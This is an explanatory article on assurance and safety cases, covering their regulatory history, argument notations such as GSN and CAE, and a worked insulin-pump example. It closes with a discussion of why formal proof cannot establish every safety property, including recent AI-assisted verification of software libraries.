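# Assurance cases: structured arguments, unprovable properties and the threshold for enough evidence

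## What an assurance case is and where the practice came from

An assurance case is a structured argument, together with the evidence for it, that a system has a stated property in a stated use and environment. Engineers name the case after the property, as in safety cases, security cases and reliability cases (*LLMs as Judges*, 2025). A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Safety cases came first, and Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) treats the assurance case as a later generalisation of the idea to other properties. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants, chemical works and offshore oil platforms.

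*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) takes its definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence, which says the case should be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and ties the claim of safety to a particular use and setting. A drug pump that is safe on a hospital ward, with nurses at hand, may not be safe on a bedside table at home, so a safety case for the ward does not cover home use.

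An assurance case sets out the reasoning that connects evidence to a conclusion, such as that an insulin pump is safe. The evidence can include documents that engineers already produce, such as test reports, risk assessments and certificates of compliance. A test report records the doses that the pump delivered on the bench, but gives no reason to think that those doses represent the ones patients will need. A risk assessment lists the ways in which the pump could do harm and estimates how likely and how severe each would be. It informs the judgement about safety but doesn't settle it. Barrell (1992), writing in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* as head of Britain's offshore safety regulator, called numerical risk assessment a tool for managers and no substitute for engineering judgement. A certificate of compliance declares that the pump meets a standard, but the reasons for thinking that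 meeting the standard makes a pump safe may never have been written down. Rushby gives the example of DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software and give no explicit rationale for them.

### The parts of a case

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through a simplified case for an insulin pump, which provides examples of most of the basic terms.

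| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement, either true or false, that the case must support | The pump is adequately safe for routine use. |
| Evidence | A record of an observation, a measurement or a proof | A laboratory log gives the dose that the pump delivered at each setting. |
| Argument | The reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim | The pump has three hazards and its makers have sufficiently reduced the risk from each, so it is adequately safe. |
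| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The pump can push a patient's blood sugar below the safe minimum. |
| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | A rare overdose that kills can be a greater risk than a common skin infection that heals. |

The claims in an assurance case come in layers. The top claim in Hawkins's case is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Three subclaims support it, one for each hazard in the log: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. Each subclaim needs evidence or further subclaims of its own. The reasoning that connects one layer to the layer above is an argument step. Engineers often draw the whole structure as a diagram, which makes weak points easier to find. For example, the step from the three subclaims to the top claim holds only if the log is complete. If the casing could also give the patient an electric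 shock, the top claim could be false even with all three subclaims true.

### Uncertainty in the world and uncertainty about it

Suppose 1,000 of these pumps are in use, each with a sensor that has a 1% chance of failing within a year. If the sensors fail independently, about ten will fail that year, though the number could easily be anything from four to 16. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call this "uncertainty in the world" (the technical word is aleatory). They give the example of someone who knows for certain that a coin is fair but still cannot predict the next toss.

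Real coins may not be fair, however. Doubt about whether a coin is fair is a different kind of uncertainty, "uncertainty about the world" (epistemic uncertainty), and more tosses will reduce it. The pump maker's 1% figure is uncertain in the same way because it came from a test. The test rig may have been badly calibrated, or its sensors may have come from a better batch than the ones on sale. The range from four to 16 includes none of that doubt, because it was calculated as if the 1% were exact.

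The two uncertainties call for different meanings of "probability". Fox and Ulkumen (2011) describe the old dispute between frequentists, who treat a probability as the long-run frequency of an event, and Bayesians, who treat it as a degree of belief. The frequentist meaning suits failing sensors but fits poorly with the statement "the test was sound". The test either was sound or was not, so a probability attached to that statement can only express how strongly somebody believes it. In the assurance literature, confidence likewise means an assessor's degree of belief that a claim is true. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, adds that confidence is rational only when it rests on reasons, which the case is meant to supply.

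Belief and frequency can enter one calculation. Rushby gives a simple version:

P(failure on a demand) = P(failure on a demand, if the system is faulty) × (1 − confidence that the system is free of faults)

If an assessor is 90% confident that the pump's software contains no relevant fault, and a faulty version would fail on one demand in 100, the probability of failure on the next demand is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. An assessor who gave no credit for careful development would have to assume a fault and establish the figure of one in 1,000 by testing alone, which takes far more tests. According to Rushby, early nuclear regulators did roughly that. He acknowledges that the calculation is simplified, since a full treatment must also justify handling the beliefs about the two numbers separately. But the formula shows that risk and confidence are different quantities, since a developer can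 claim a risk of one in a million on untrustworthy evidence.

### From prescribed measures to an argued case

Early safety laws mostly specified what owners had to install. The American Steamboat Act of 1852 required pressure tests and a safety valve for boilers. In 1862 a pumping engine's beam broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, suffocating 204 miners, and Parliament then required at least two outlets from every seam. Such rules can work. An 1899 assessment cited by Rushby counted 561 British boiler explosions in the decade from 1866 and 317 in the decade from 1886, although better design and operation also contributed to the decline. But each rule is written in response to a past accident, so it helps little with a new kind of machine.

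Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, use the example of a cliff to explain how goal-setting rules differ from prescriptive ones. A prescriptive rule requires the owner to put a rail one metre high along the edge, which an inspector can check with just a tape measure. A goal-setting rule requires the owner to prevent people from falling over, whether by building a fence, closing the path or some other means, so somebody has to judge whether the chosen measure is enough.

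Laws that set safety goals are older than safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a paper by an Australian offshore safety official, quotes the Factories Act 1961, which restated law from the early 1900s: "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced". The Act did not specify which parts were dangerous or what counted as secure. Safety-case regimes added a duty on the operator to demonstrate in writing that its measures achieve the goal.

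The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire and released radioactivity. The fire led to Britain's first nuclear licensing law and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. According to Rushby, the industry wrote safety cases for its designs from the 1950s, so 1965, which histories tend to give as the starting date, marks a legal footing for an existing practice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) places the formal introduction of the safety case in that year. Site licensing was already in the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959, and the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 consolidated earlier law. Wilkinson locates the duty to produce and maintain a safety case in a standard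 condition of the licence.

Outside the nuclear industry, the change began with a committee under Lord Robens, which reviewed British health and safety law without being prompted by a particular disaster. Robens argued in his 1972 report that those who create risks are responsible for controlling them, that regulations should set goals, and that precautions should be in proportion to the risk. Parliament based the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 on these ideas, and the Act created a new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

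In the same year, several tonnes of cyclohexane escaped from a chemical plant at Flixborough after a botched modification, and the explosion killed 28 people. The HSE was still preparing new rules for such plants when a factory at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. The European directive that followed drew heavily on the British work, and Britain put it into effect in 1984. Manufacturers had to write a safety report covering their dangerous substances, the accidents these could cause and the measures against them.

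None of this applied offshore. In July 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, published his report on 12 November 1990 with 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. He wanted operators to submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator, which would either accept or refuse it. Some in the industry objected that formal acceptance went beyond the rules for plants on land, where a report only had to give certain information. Barrell replied that it made no sense to demand a demonstration of safety and then decline to judge whether it succeeded.

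Rushby reports that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade. A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of that drop was due to safety cases, because the same reforms also created a single, much larger regulator. Barrell says its staff grew from about 100 to 226 in its first year. Sujan and colleagues reviewed six industries and also found that empirical evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases is a problem.

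These early cases were narratives, and the argument in them could be hard to find. In the late 1970s British engineers were considering an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system. They had no good way to fit the computers into the narrative, so they required an explicit argument for why the evidence met the safety goals. Even so, three researchers who studied industrial safety cases in 1995 had to annotate and cross-reference the documents to extract the argument. The layered form of claims and subclaims became common in the 1990s.

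By then the practice was spreading. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment in 1996. In 2006 it lost a Nimrod aircraft whose safety case proved badly deficient. Railways and parts of the car industry also adopted safety cases, and the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of infusion pumps for one. Feakins and colleagues add high-rise buildings to the list. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that several leading AI developers now refer to safety cases in their risk frameworks.

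### Who writes the case and who decides

The company that creates the risk writes the case. The operator of a platform or the maker of a pump knows the system better than any inspector could, and Wilkinson thinks most of the benefit comes from preparing the case rather than from the finished document. One offshore operator, expecting the new regulations, moved its living quarters to a separate structure 70 metres from the main complex. Another found long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent some £6 million to fix this. Cullen likewise thought the case's main purpose was to assure the operators themselves that they had been systematic, with satisfying the regulator second.

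The assessor should be independent of the author, and may be a regulator, as in the offshore industry, or a specialist safety assessor. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes assessors as reviewing the case without rebuilding it, though they may commission their own analyses. They also need to look at the plant. Wilkinson had seen poor cases submitted for well-run installations and flattering cases for poor ones.

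The assessment ends with a decision about whether the system may operate. Offshore, running a platform in any way other than the accepted case describes is an offence, so the operator has in effect written its own prescriptive rules. The decision is made again when the system or its use changes, which is why Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case should run from early development to decommissioning.

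For the worst failures on an airliner, the usual target is a rate no higher than one in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that to support such a figure by testing alone, engineers would have to run the system without failure for around 115,000 years. Mathematical proof can establish that a program satisfies a written specification, but not that the specification captures everything that keeps people safe. The assessor still has to say yes or no, and so must judge whether the argument for safety is good enough when nobody can prove the system safe or test it fully.

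## How the argument is put together

An assessor can judge an argument only if its parts are visible. Engineers mostly divide arguments in a way that goes back to the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who examined what good arguments have in common in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, explain that he separated the features that hold in every field from those that depend on the field. Assuring a ship's hull takes different knowledge from assuring a chatbot, but both arguments must get from facts to a conclusion.

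### Toulmin's model

Toulmin's model has six elements. Suppose an engineer claims that an infusion pump will deliver insulin accurately on a hospital ward. The claim is the first element, and the facts that support it are the data, such as the doses the pump delivered in a laboratory. The warrant is the reason for thinking that the data support the claim, in this case that a pump that is accurate in the laboratory will also be accurate on a ward. If a colleague doubts this, the engineer needs backing for the warrant, perhaps a study that compared the two settings for similar pumps. A qualifier, such as "almost certainly", expresses how strongly the data support the claim. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the claim might be false, such as a nurse fitting the wrong size of syringe.

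Hawkins points out that the claim of one such argument can serve as data for the next, which produces the layers of claims and subclaims in an assurance case.

### Claims-Argument-Evidence

Adelard, a British safety consultancy, based its Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) notation on Toulmin's model and on its experience with safety cases, including work in the 1980s on the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra equate a CAE claim with Toulmin's claim and CAE evidence with his data. The CAE "argument" combines his warrant with its backing, so it has to give both the reasoning and the grounds for trusting it. In CAE, "argument" refers to a single step, although most people would use the word for the whole structure.

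Bishop and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument. A deterministic argument applies fixed rules to reach a true-or-false answer, as when a formal proof shows that the pump's software never requests more than a set rate. A probabilistic argument produces a number, such as a failure rate estimated from tests. A qualitative argument relies on evidence only indirectly linked to the property, such as the skill of the staff or compliance with a standard. Other things being equal, Bishop and colleagues prefer deterministic arguments, then probabilistic ones, then qualitative ones.

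### Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and Toulmin's work strongly influenced them too. The definitions now come from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). (SCSC stands for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British body.) A GSN diagram has six main elements:

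- A goal is a rectangle that contains one claim, written as a full sentence.
- A strategy is a parallelogram that describes how the goals below it support the goal above, for example "argument over all hazards".
- A solution is a circle that refers to an item of evidence, such as a test report. It makes no claim of its own.
- A context element defines a term or limits the scope of a claim. It might refer to the document that lists the wards where nurses may use the pump.
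- An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, in an oval marked "A".
- A justification, in an oval marked "J", explains why the author chose a particular goal or strategy.

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements of the argument. A solid arrowhead means that one element supports another, and a hollow one attaches a context, assumption or justification. Contexts and assumptions apply to everything beneath the element they are attached to, while a justification applies only to that element. The arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

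| Toulmin | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claim | Goal |
| Data | Evidence | Solution |
| Warrant | Argument | Strategy |
| Backing | Argument | Justification |
| Qualifier | No separate element | No separate element |
| Rebuttal | No separate element | Challenge, since 2021 |

Both notations therefore began with symbols for the parts of Toulmin's model that build an argument up, but none for the parts that limit it. The 2021 edition of GSN added a dashed arrow that a reviewer can use to challenge any element. An author can qualify a claim only in its wording, as Hawkins does by claiming that a pump is "adequately" safe.

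GSN also lets an author omit strategies and justifications, so a diagram may show two goals supporting a third with no explanation of why the two are sufficient. The working group warns that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true.

### The argument blocks of Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is a stricter version of CAE. In a conventional case, the author can give an argument step any form. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) think this freedom confuses authors and allows errors, so Assurance 2.0 permits only five kinds of step, which they call blocks.

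| Block | What the step does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Overdose" becomes "more than 10% above the prescribed dose". |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim over components, periods, hazards or other parts | The pump is safe if it is safe from each hazard. |
| Substitution | Infers a claim about one thing from a claim about another | The design limits the dose and the software matches the design, so the software limits the dose. |
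| Calculation | Works out a figure from the figures in the subclaims | The failure rates of the motor and the sensor give a failure rate for the pump. |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about what it records | A report shows that the pump passed 500 tests. |

Every step needs a written justification, and most also have a sideclaim, a condition that must hold for the step to work. Bloomfield and Rushby give the logic of a step as follows, where the arrow means that the left side guarantees the right:

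(sideclaim and all subclaims) → parent claim

Logically, then, the sideclaim is just another subclaim. It is kept separate because it is about whether the other subclaims are enough, rather than about the pump itself. An author can support a sideclaim with evidence or a case of its own, or leave it as an open assumption.

Software can check the form of a case because there are so few kinds of step. It checks that everything connects to a single top claim and that every branch ends in evidence, an assumption or a doubt that somebody has accepted. It does not interpret the sentences in the boxes, so people still have to judge whether each step is sound. Having few kinds of step also helps with numerical confidence, which *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calculates from the way a case breaks down its claims.

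### An infusion pump, from top claim to test report

The following case is for a fictitious insulin pump. Its distinction between requested and unrequested insulin comes from an example in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues. The support for each claim is indented beneath it.

- Claim 1 (top claim): The pump does not deliver a harmful overdose in hospital use.
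    - Argument step (concretion): Give "harmful overdose" and "hospital use" exact meanings.
    - Sideclaim: An excess of 10% or less in an hour harms nobody, and hospitals use the pump only as its guide describes.
    - Claim 2: When staff follow the guide, no patient receives more than 10% above the prescribed dose in any hour.
        - Argument step (decomposition): Deal with each hazard on the hazard list.
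        - Sideclaim: The hazard list is complete, and the hazards cannot combine to exceed the limit.
        - Claim 3: The pump delivers no insulin that nobody has requested.
        - Claim 4: The pump rejects any request for more than 10% above the prescribed dose.
        - Claim 5: If the motor runs too fast, a cut-off stops it before the pump delivers more than 10% above the requested dose.
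            - Argument step (substitution): Infer how the cut-off will behave on a ward from how it behaved in tests.
            - Sideclaim: The tests reproduced conditions on a ward, and the cut-off in the tests was identical to those on sale.
            - Claim 6: The cut-off stopped the motor in time in 500 successive tests, with no other failures.
                - Argument step (evidence incorporation): Read the results from the test report.
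                - Sideclaim: The report is accurate and leaves out no tests.
                - Evidence: Test report 14, which gives the dose delivered in each test.

Claims 3 and 4 would need their own branches, but the case already has a flaw, which the sideclaim under Claim 2 helps to find. Suppose a nurse requests 8% too much insulin and the motor also runs 8% too fast. The pump accepts the request because it is within the limit in Claim 4, and the cut-off does nothing because the motor is within the limit in Claim 5. The patient receives about 17% too much (1.08 × 1.08 = 1.17). All three subclaims can therefore be true while Claim 2 is false. Lowering both limits to 4% would solve the problem, since two errors of 4% add up to about 8%. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for this check when they say that a breakdown by hazard must consider the hazards in combination as well as individually.

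The other half of the sideclaim, that the list is complete, is harder to establish. Hawkins and colleagues point out that whether requested and unrequested insulin cover every case depends on how those terms are defined. Some pumps accept instructions over Bluetooth, so an attacker could send one. If "requested" means requested by anyone, Claim 3 does not cover the attack. If it means requested by the staff, the makers have to show that the pump can distinguish the staff's instructions from anyone else's.

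Engineers usually support a claim of completeness by showing that qualified people searched for hazards with a recognised method and that others reviewed the result. This is evidence that they searched well, but they may still have missed something. In Hawkins's example, the hazard log omits allergic reactions to the pump's materials, although these were known from earlier pumps. The developers add the hazard to the log and a new claim to the argument. Hawkins also wants users to have a way to report new hazards once the pump is in service, so the support for this sideclaim is never quite finished.

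### What a test measured and what it means

Claims 5 and 6 are separate because a test report can directly support only a statement about the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby call the lower claim "something measured" and the upper one "something useful". They recommend a separate step for each, so that nobody can add an interpretation unnoticed when reading the report.

The wording of the measured claim matters too. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case that rests on the claim that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass 500 tests if nobody counts the failures. They change the claim to N successive successes with no other failures, which an unreliable system is much less likely to achieve. Claim 6 follows their wording.

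Their example from software is code coverage, which measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a program. One demanding version is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose the pump's software stops the motor if the reservoir is empty or the door is open. To achieve MC/DC, the testers must show that each condition can change the decision by itself, and do the same for every other decision in the program.

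"Our tests achieved MC/DC" (modified condition/decision coverage) is a claim about a measurement. It is used to support a more useful claim, that the program contains no unreachable code, meaning instructions that can never run. Unreachable code can be dangerous because one of those instructions might be a safety check. The first claim supports the second because any instruction that ran during a test is reachable. This inference still needs a sideclaim that the measuring tool worked and that the pumps on sale contain the same program.

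The useful claim is also narrower than it may sound, because an instruction can be reachable and still calculate the wrong dose. Coverage can't reveal a safety check that the programmers forgot to write, since it measures only code that exists. An author who goes straight from a coverage report to "the software is safe" skips several steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

### Must the steps be deductive?

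An argument step is deductive if the subclaims guarantee the claim above them, and inductive if they only support it strongly. Safety cases usually contain both. Hawkins and colleagues say inductive arguments typically dominate, and many engineers see nothing wrong with that.

Rushby (2017) gives the reasons for the inductive view in a set of slides. Faults and outside events occur at random. Engineers have incomplete knowledge of the world, and even of the systems they designed, and their methods and reasoning may be flawed. They therefore cannot expect to prove the top claim of an assurance case, and the evidence can only strongly suggest that the claim is true. On this view, a case with only deductive steps would give a false impression of certainty.

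Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless want steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". They argue that if the subclaims merely suggest the claim above them, either the reasoning is wrong or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. Their approach, which they call natural language deductivism, treats the case as an informal counterpart to a mathematical proof. The premises are plausible rather than certain, so the conclusion is only plausible too. People who thought that real arguments do not work this way first used the name as an insult, and Bloomfield and Rushby say they adopt it with pride.

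Neither side thinks a case can make its top claim certain, but they disagree about where in the argument the uncertainty should go. If the step from Claims 3, 4 and 5 to Claim 2 is inductive, the assessor has to judge overall how well controlling three hazards supports the claim that no overdose will occur, and the 17% overdose would be easy to overlook. If the step is deductive, the author has to write down what else must be true for Claim 2 to follow, and the assessor can challenge that statement directly.

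Deduction is harder to achieve lower in the argument. Even if the tests reproduced ward conditions perfectly, 500 successes would not guarantee Claim 5, because a cut-off that fails six times in 1,000 still has about a 5% chance of passing 500 tests in a row. The author can make the step more rigorous by weakening the claim, for example to "the cut-off fails less than once in 100 demands", with a stated level of confidence and a sideclaim that the statistical method applies. The claims above must then change too. Claim 2 can no longer be that *no* patient receives an excessive dose, and Claim 1 becomes a claim about how often harmful overdoses occur.

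An author can also make any step deductive by adding the sideclaim "if these subclaims are true, so is the claim above", but this gives an assessor nothing more to investigate. Bloomfield and Rushby allow something similar in unfinished cases, where a sideclaim that amounts to "something is missing here" serves as a reminder of the gap. In a finished case, requiring deductive steps helps only if the sideclaims are specific enough that an assessor could find them false.

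Papers on safety cases for artificial intelligence allow both deductive and inductive reasoning. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also uses natural language deductivism, but with a looser rule under which deductive steps must be valid and inductive steps must reach a threshold of probability or credibility fixed in advance. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) assigns a form of reasoning to each type of argument. It classes a comparison with an existing system as inductive or statistical, and an argument from compliance with guidelines as deductive. The second label is questionable because compliance guarantees safety only if every system that follows the guidelines is safe, and that sideclaim is usually the hardest part to support. Bishop and colleagues put compliance among the qualitative arguments, their least preferred kind.

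### Should confidence have its own argument?

Sideclaims put the reasons for trusting a step inside the main argument, but Hawkins and colleagues propose taking many of those reasons out. They complain that authors include anything that might be relevant to safety, so a claim that a cut-off stops the motor may appear next to a claim that the testers were well trained. The resulting argument is often long and rambling, and important omissions become hard to see.

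One proposal is to write two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its parts, and each claim must have a direct role in the chain of causes that leads to a hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons to believe the safety argument. In the pump's case, Claim 5 belongs in the safety argument because the cut-off prevents an overdose. The accuracy of test report 14 belongs in the confidence argument because an error in the report might hide a fault that causes an overdose, but would not cause one itself.

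In a GSN diagram, a small black square on a connecting line marks a connection in the safety argument that needs its own justification. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three kinds of connection, which link a claim to its subclaims, to its evidence, or to context the argument relies on, such as a hazard list. For each one, the person writing the case gives reasons for believing the connection, identifies what remains unknown, and explains why those gaps are acceptable. A gap may be acceptable because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or because the rest of the case doesn't depend much on it.

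One of their examples is the document that describes the pump's design. The word processor might have corrupted it, in which case the safety argument would be about a different pump from the one being made. They answer that there are no reports of the word processor doing this, and that tests of the actual pump would reveal a mismatch. Such corruption is unlikely, but the example shows why they want to keep this kind of material separate from the argument about hazards.

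Bishop and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar split between claims about the system and claims about the quality of the case. GSN now includes the black squares, and Hawkins has since added a third argument, about how people operate the system. Hawkins and colleagues report from preliminary experience that separation made their arguments clearer and the core safety argument smaller. They also concede that a large case may have too many connections to give each one its own confidence argument, so authors may have to focus on the most important ones.

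McGeorge and Glomsrud, of the Norwegian assurance company DNV, think a special confidence argument is unnecessary. In their version of GSN, every step carries a justification explaining why its reasoning is valid in the circumstances. If an assessor has good reason to trust the premises and the justification, they argue, confidence in the conclusion follows automatically. They too want to reduce clutter, and their first rule is to "use arguments for argumentation only". Under this rule, a well-established test method should stay in its own manual, and the case should cite the results and explain why the method was suitable.

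Their objection is persuasive when a justification is short. The reason for using a standard test may take two sentences, and a separate argument would only make it harder to find. The objection is less persuasive for the hazard list, where the justification depends on who looked for hazards, which method they used and who reviewed the work. Those claims need evidence, so the justification becomes an argument wherever the author puts it. Checking steps one at a time can also miss a weakness that several of them share. If the same faulty instrument produced the evidence for Claims 3 and 5, each step might look well justified by itself. Hawkins and colleagues want the overall confidence argument to cover such shared weaknesses.

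However, when the safety and confidence arguments are separate, someone who reads only the safety argument can miss the support for a condition on which its conclusion depends. In the example from Hawkins and colleagues, the condition is that the hazard list is complete, a claim that belongs to the confidence argument. Bloomfield and Rushby's sideclaim keeps such a condition next to the step that depends on it, and the author can still put the supporting detail in a separate case.

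## Why some properties cannot be formally proven

A formal proof shows mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a precise specification. It can cover every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried.

The insulin pump's software gives a small example. It must reject any request for more than 10% above the prescribed dose. Let r be the requested dose and p the prescribed dose, both in hundredths of a unit of insulin. The program follows one rule:

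If 10r > 11p, reject the request. Otherwise, deliver r.

The specification is that no request makes the pump deliver more than 1.1p. If 10r > 11p, the pump delivers nothing, which is within the limit. Otherwise 10r ≤ 11p, and dividing by 10 gives r ≤ 1.1p, so the dose is within the limit. This proves the specification for all doses without testing particular ones.

Proofs about real software are too long to check by eye, so engineers use a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Checkers can have bugs too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how programmers have rewritten the core of Lean, a popular checker, in several programming languages, because two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

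Even a perfect checker can establish only part of what an assessor needs to know. Rushby divides the goal, that a system does what its customer wants, into four claims.

| Claim | Example | Can a proof establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements express what people want. | Patients are safe if no dose is more than 10% too high. | No |
| The assumptions describe the world correctly. | The motor delivers the dose that the software requests. | No |
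| The specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions. | A limit on requests also limits the doses that patients receive. | Yes, if both documents are formal |
| The program satisfies the specification, given the assumptions. | The pump's rule enforces the limit. | Yes |

A proof can relate one formal document to another, but it can't relate a document to people's wishes or to a physical motor. Engineers may also fail to find a proof where one is possible in principle. Altogether there are five obstacles:

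- No method can decide every case (undecidability).
- The proof may cost too much.
- The specification may leave out something that people need.
- The model may differ from the real system.
- The property may have no agreed formal definition.

### Undecidability

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published the central result, Rice's theorem, in 1953. It applies to any property P of the partial functions that programs compute. (A partial function may have no output for some inputs, because the program runs forever.) If at least one such function has P and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that the program computes has P. To "decide" means always to stop with the right answer, yes or no.

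The theorem applies only to properties of what a program computes. These include most properties that matter for safety, such as whether a program ever requests too much insulin, but not properties such as whether the program is under 500 lines long.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program M and input x, whether M eventually stops when it runs on x. Now suppose that somebody had a perfect overdose detector, an algorithm that could tell whether any given program ever requests more than ten units of insulin. To find out whether M stops on x, they could write a new program, N, with two instructions:

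1. Run M on x and ignore its output.
2. Request 11 units of insulin.

N requests the insulin only if M stops, so the detector's output for N would show whether M stops on x. No algorithm can determine that for every M and x, so the detector cannot exist.

The general proof has the same form. Suppose the function with no outputs lacks P. The second instruction then becomes "run a program that has P, using the new input", and N has P exactly when M stops. If the function with no outputs has P, the same argument works for the property "not P".

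Engineers can still prove properties of particular programs, as the pump's rule shows. Rice's theorem only rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs. Verification tools avoid this limit by sometimes giving no answer. An engineer can then supply a hint or simplify the program.

However, a given proof system cannot prove every safe program safe. Suppose a trustworthy proof system contained a proof for every program that never requests more than ten units. We could then build the impossible detector. It would search through all possible proofs while also running the program on every input, a little at a time, looking for an overdose. One of the two searches would eventually succeed. But engineers are unlikely to come across a safe program that cannot be proven safe by accident, because they can choose a design whose safety they know how to explain.

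Undecidability also disappears, in theory, for a device with fixed memory. Its program can be in only finitely many states, so a computer could check them all, though this can take too long to be practical.

### The cost of a proof

If each dose in the pump's rule occupies 16 bits, a computer could try all of the about four billion pairs of doses. But a program with 100 bytes of memory has up to 2^800 possible states, or more than 10^240. Engineers call this growth "state explosion".

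Proofs avoid this problem by covering many states at once, as the two cases in the pump's proof do. For software that runs continuously, engineers look for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step of the program preserves. If "the reservoir record is never negative" is an invariant, it still holds after a million steps, without anyone having to examine each one. However, a large program needs many invariants that fit together, and finding them has traditionally taken experts years.

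The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Researchers in Australia completed its proof in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and the proof at 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. The web author andygauge puts the effort at about 25 person-years. The proof showed that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires, which also rules out crashes. The 2009 version assumed that the hardware, the start-up code, some low-level code and the compiler, which translates C into processor instructions, were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program.

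Neural networks are harder to verify than conventional software of similar size, because there is no programmer who designed their internal steps and can explain why they work. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Each unit has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of cases.

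In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm a counterexample to a property, but any method that always found counterexamples quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. This result concerns the worst case, and Katz and colleagues did verify useful properties of small networks. They worked on 45 networks for a drone collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Their method split the units into cases only when it had to.

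Tools have improved a lot since then. Leading tools can handle some networks with millions of parameters, and eight teams entered VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, in 2025. A typical task is to prove that no tiny change to a particular photograph will alter the label a network gives it. That falls far short of proving something about every photograph, or about a language model with many billions of parameters. The prominent proof projects of 2026, from companies such as Anthropic, Theorem and Zellic, verified conventional programs rather than trained networks.

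### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, showed how much more practical formal verification had become for conventional software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its Claude model proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use).

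The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can show that a decompression program handled a billion files without crashing, but not that it will handle the next one. Claude turned the existing tests into specifications that covered every input up to a certain size, then wrote the proofs. Rocq, a separate proof checker, checked them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives their length in its title, although *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) refers to a billion lines.

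Trying to write a proof also uncovered bugs. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Another could make a decompression program write outside its allocated memory. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) and the Ukrainian report give the scope of the guarantees.

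| | What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. | Whether its output is correct |
| Inputs | Anything under 64 MB at 239 entry points | Larger inputs and other ways into the libraries |
| Programs | Programs that do one thing at a time, with all their code in one file | Programs that run several tasks at once |
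| Environment | A model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux | Other processors and physical faults |

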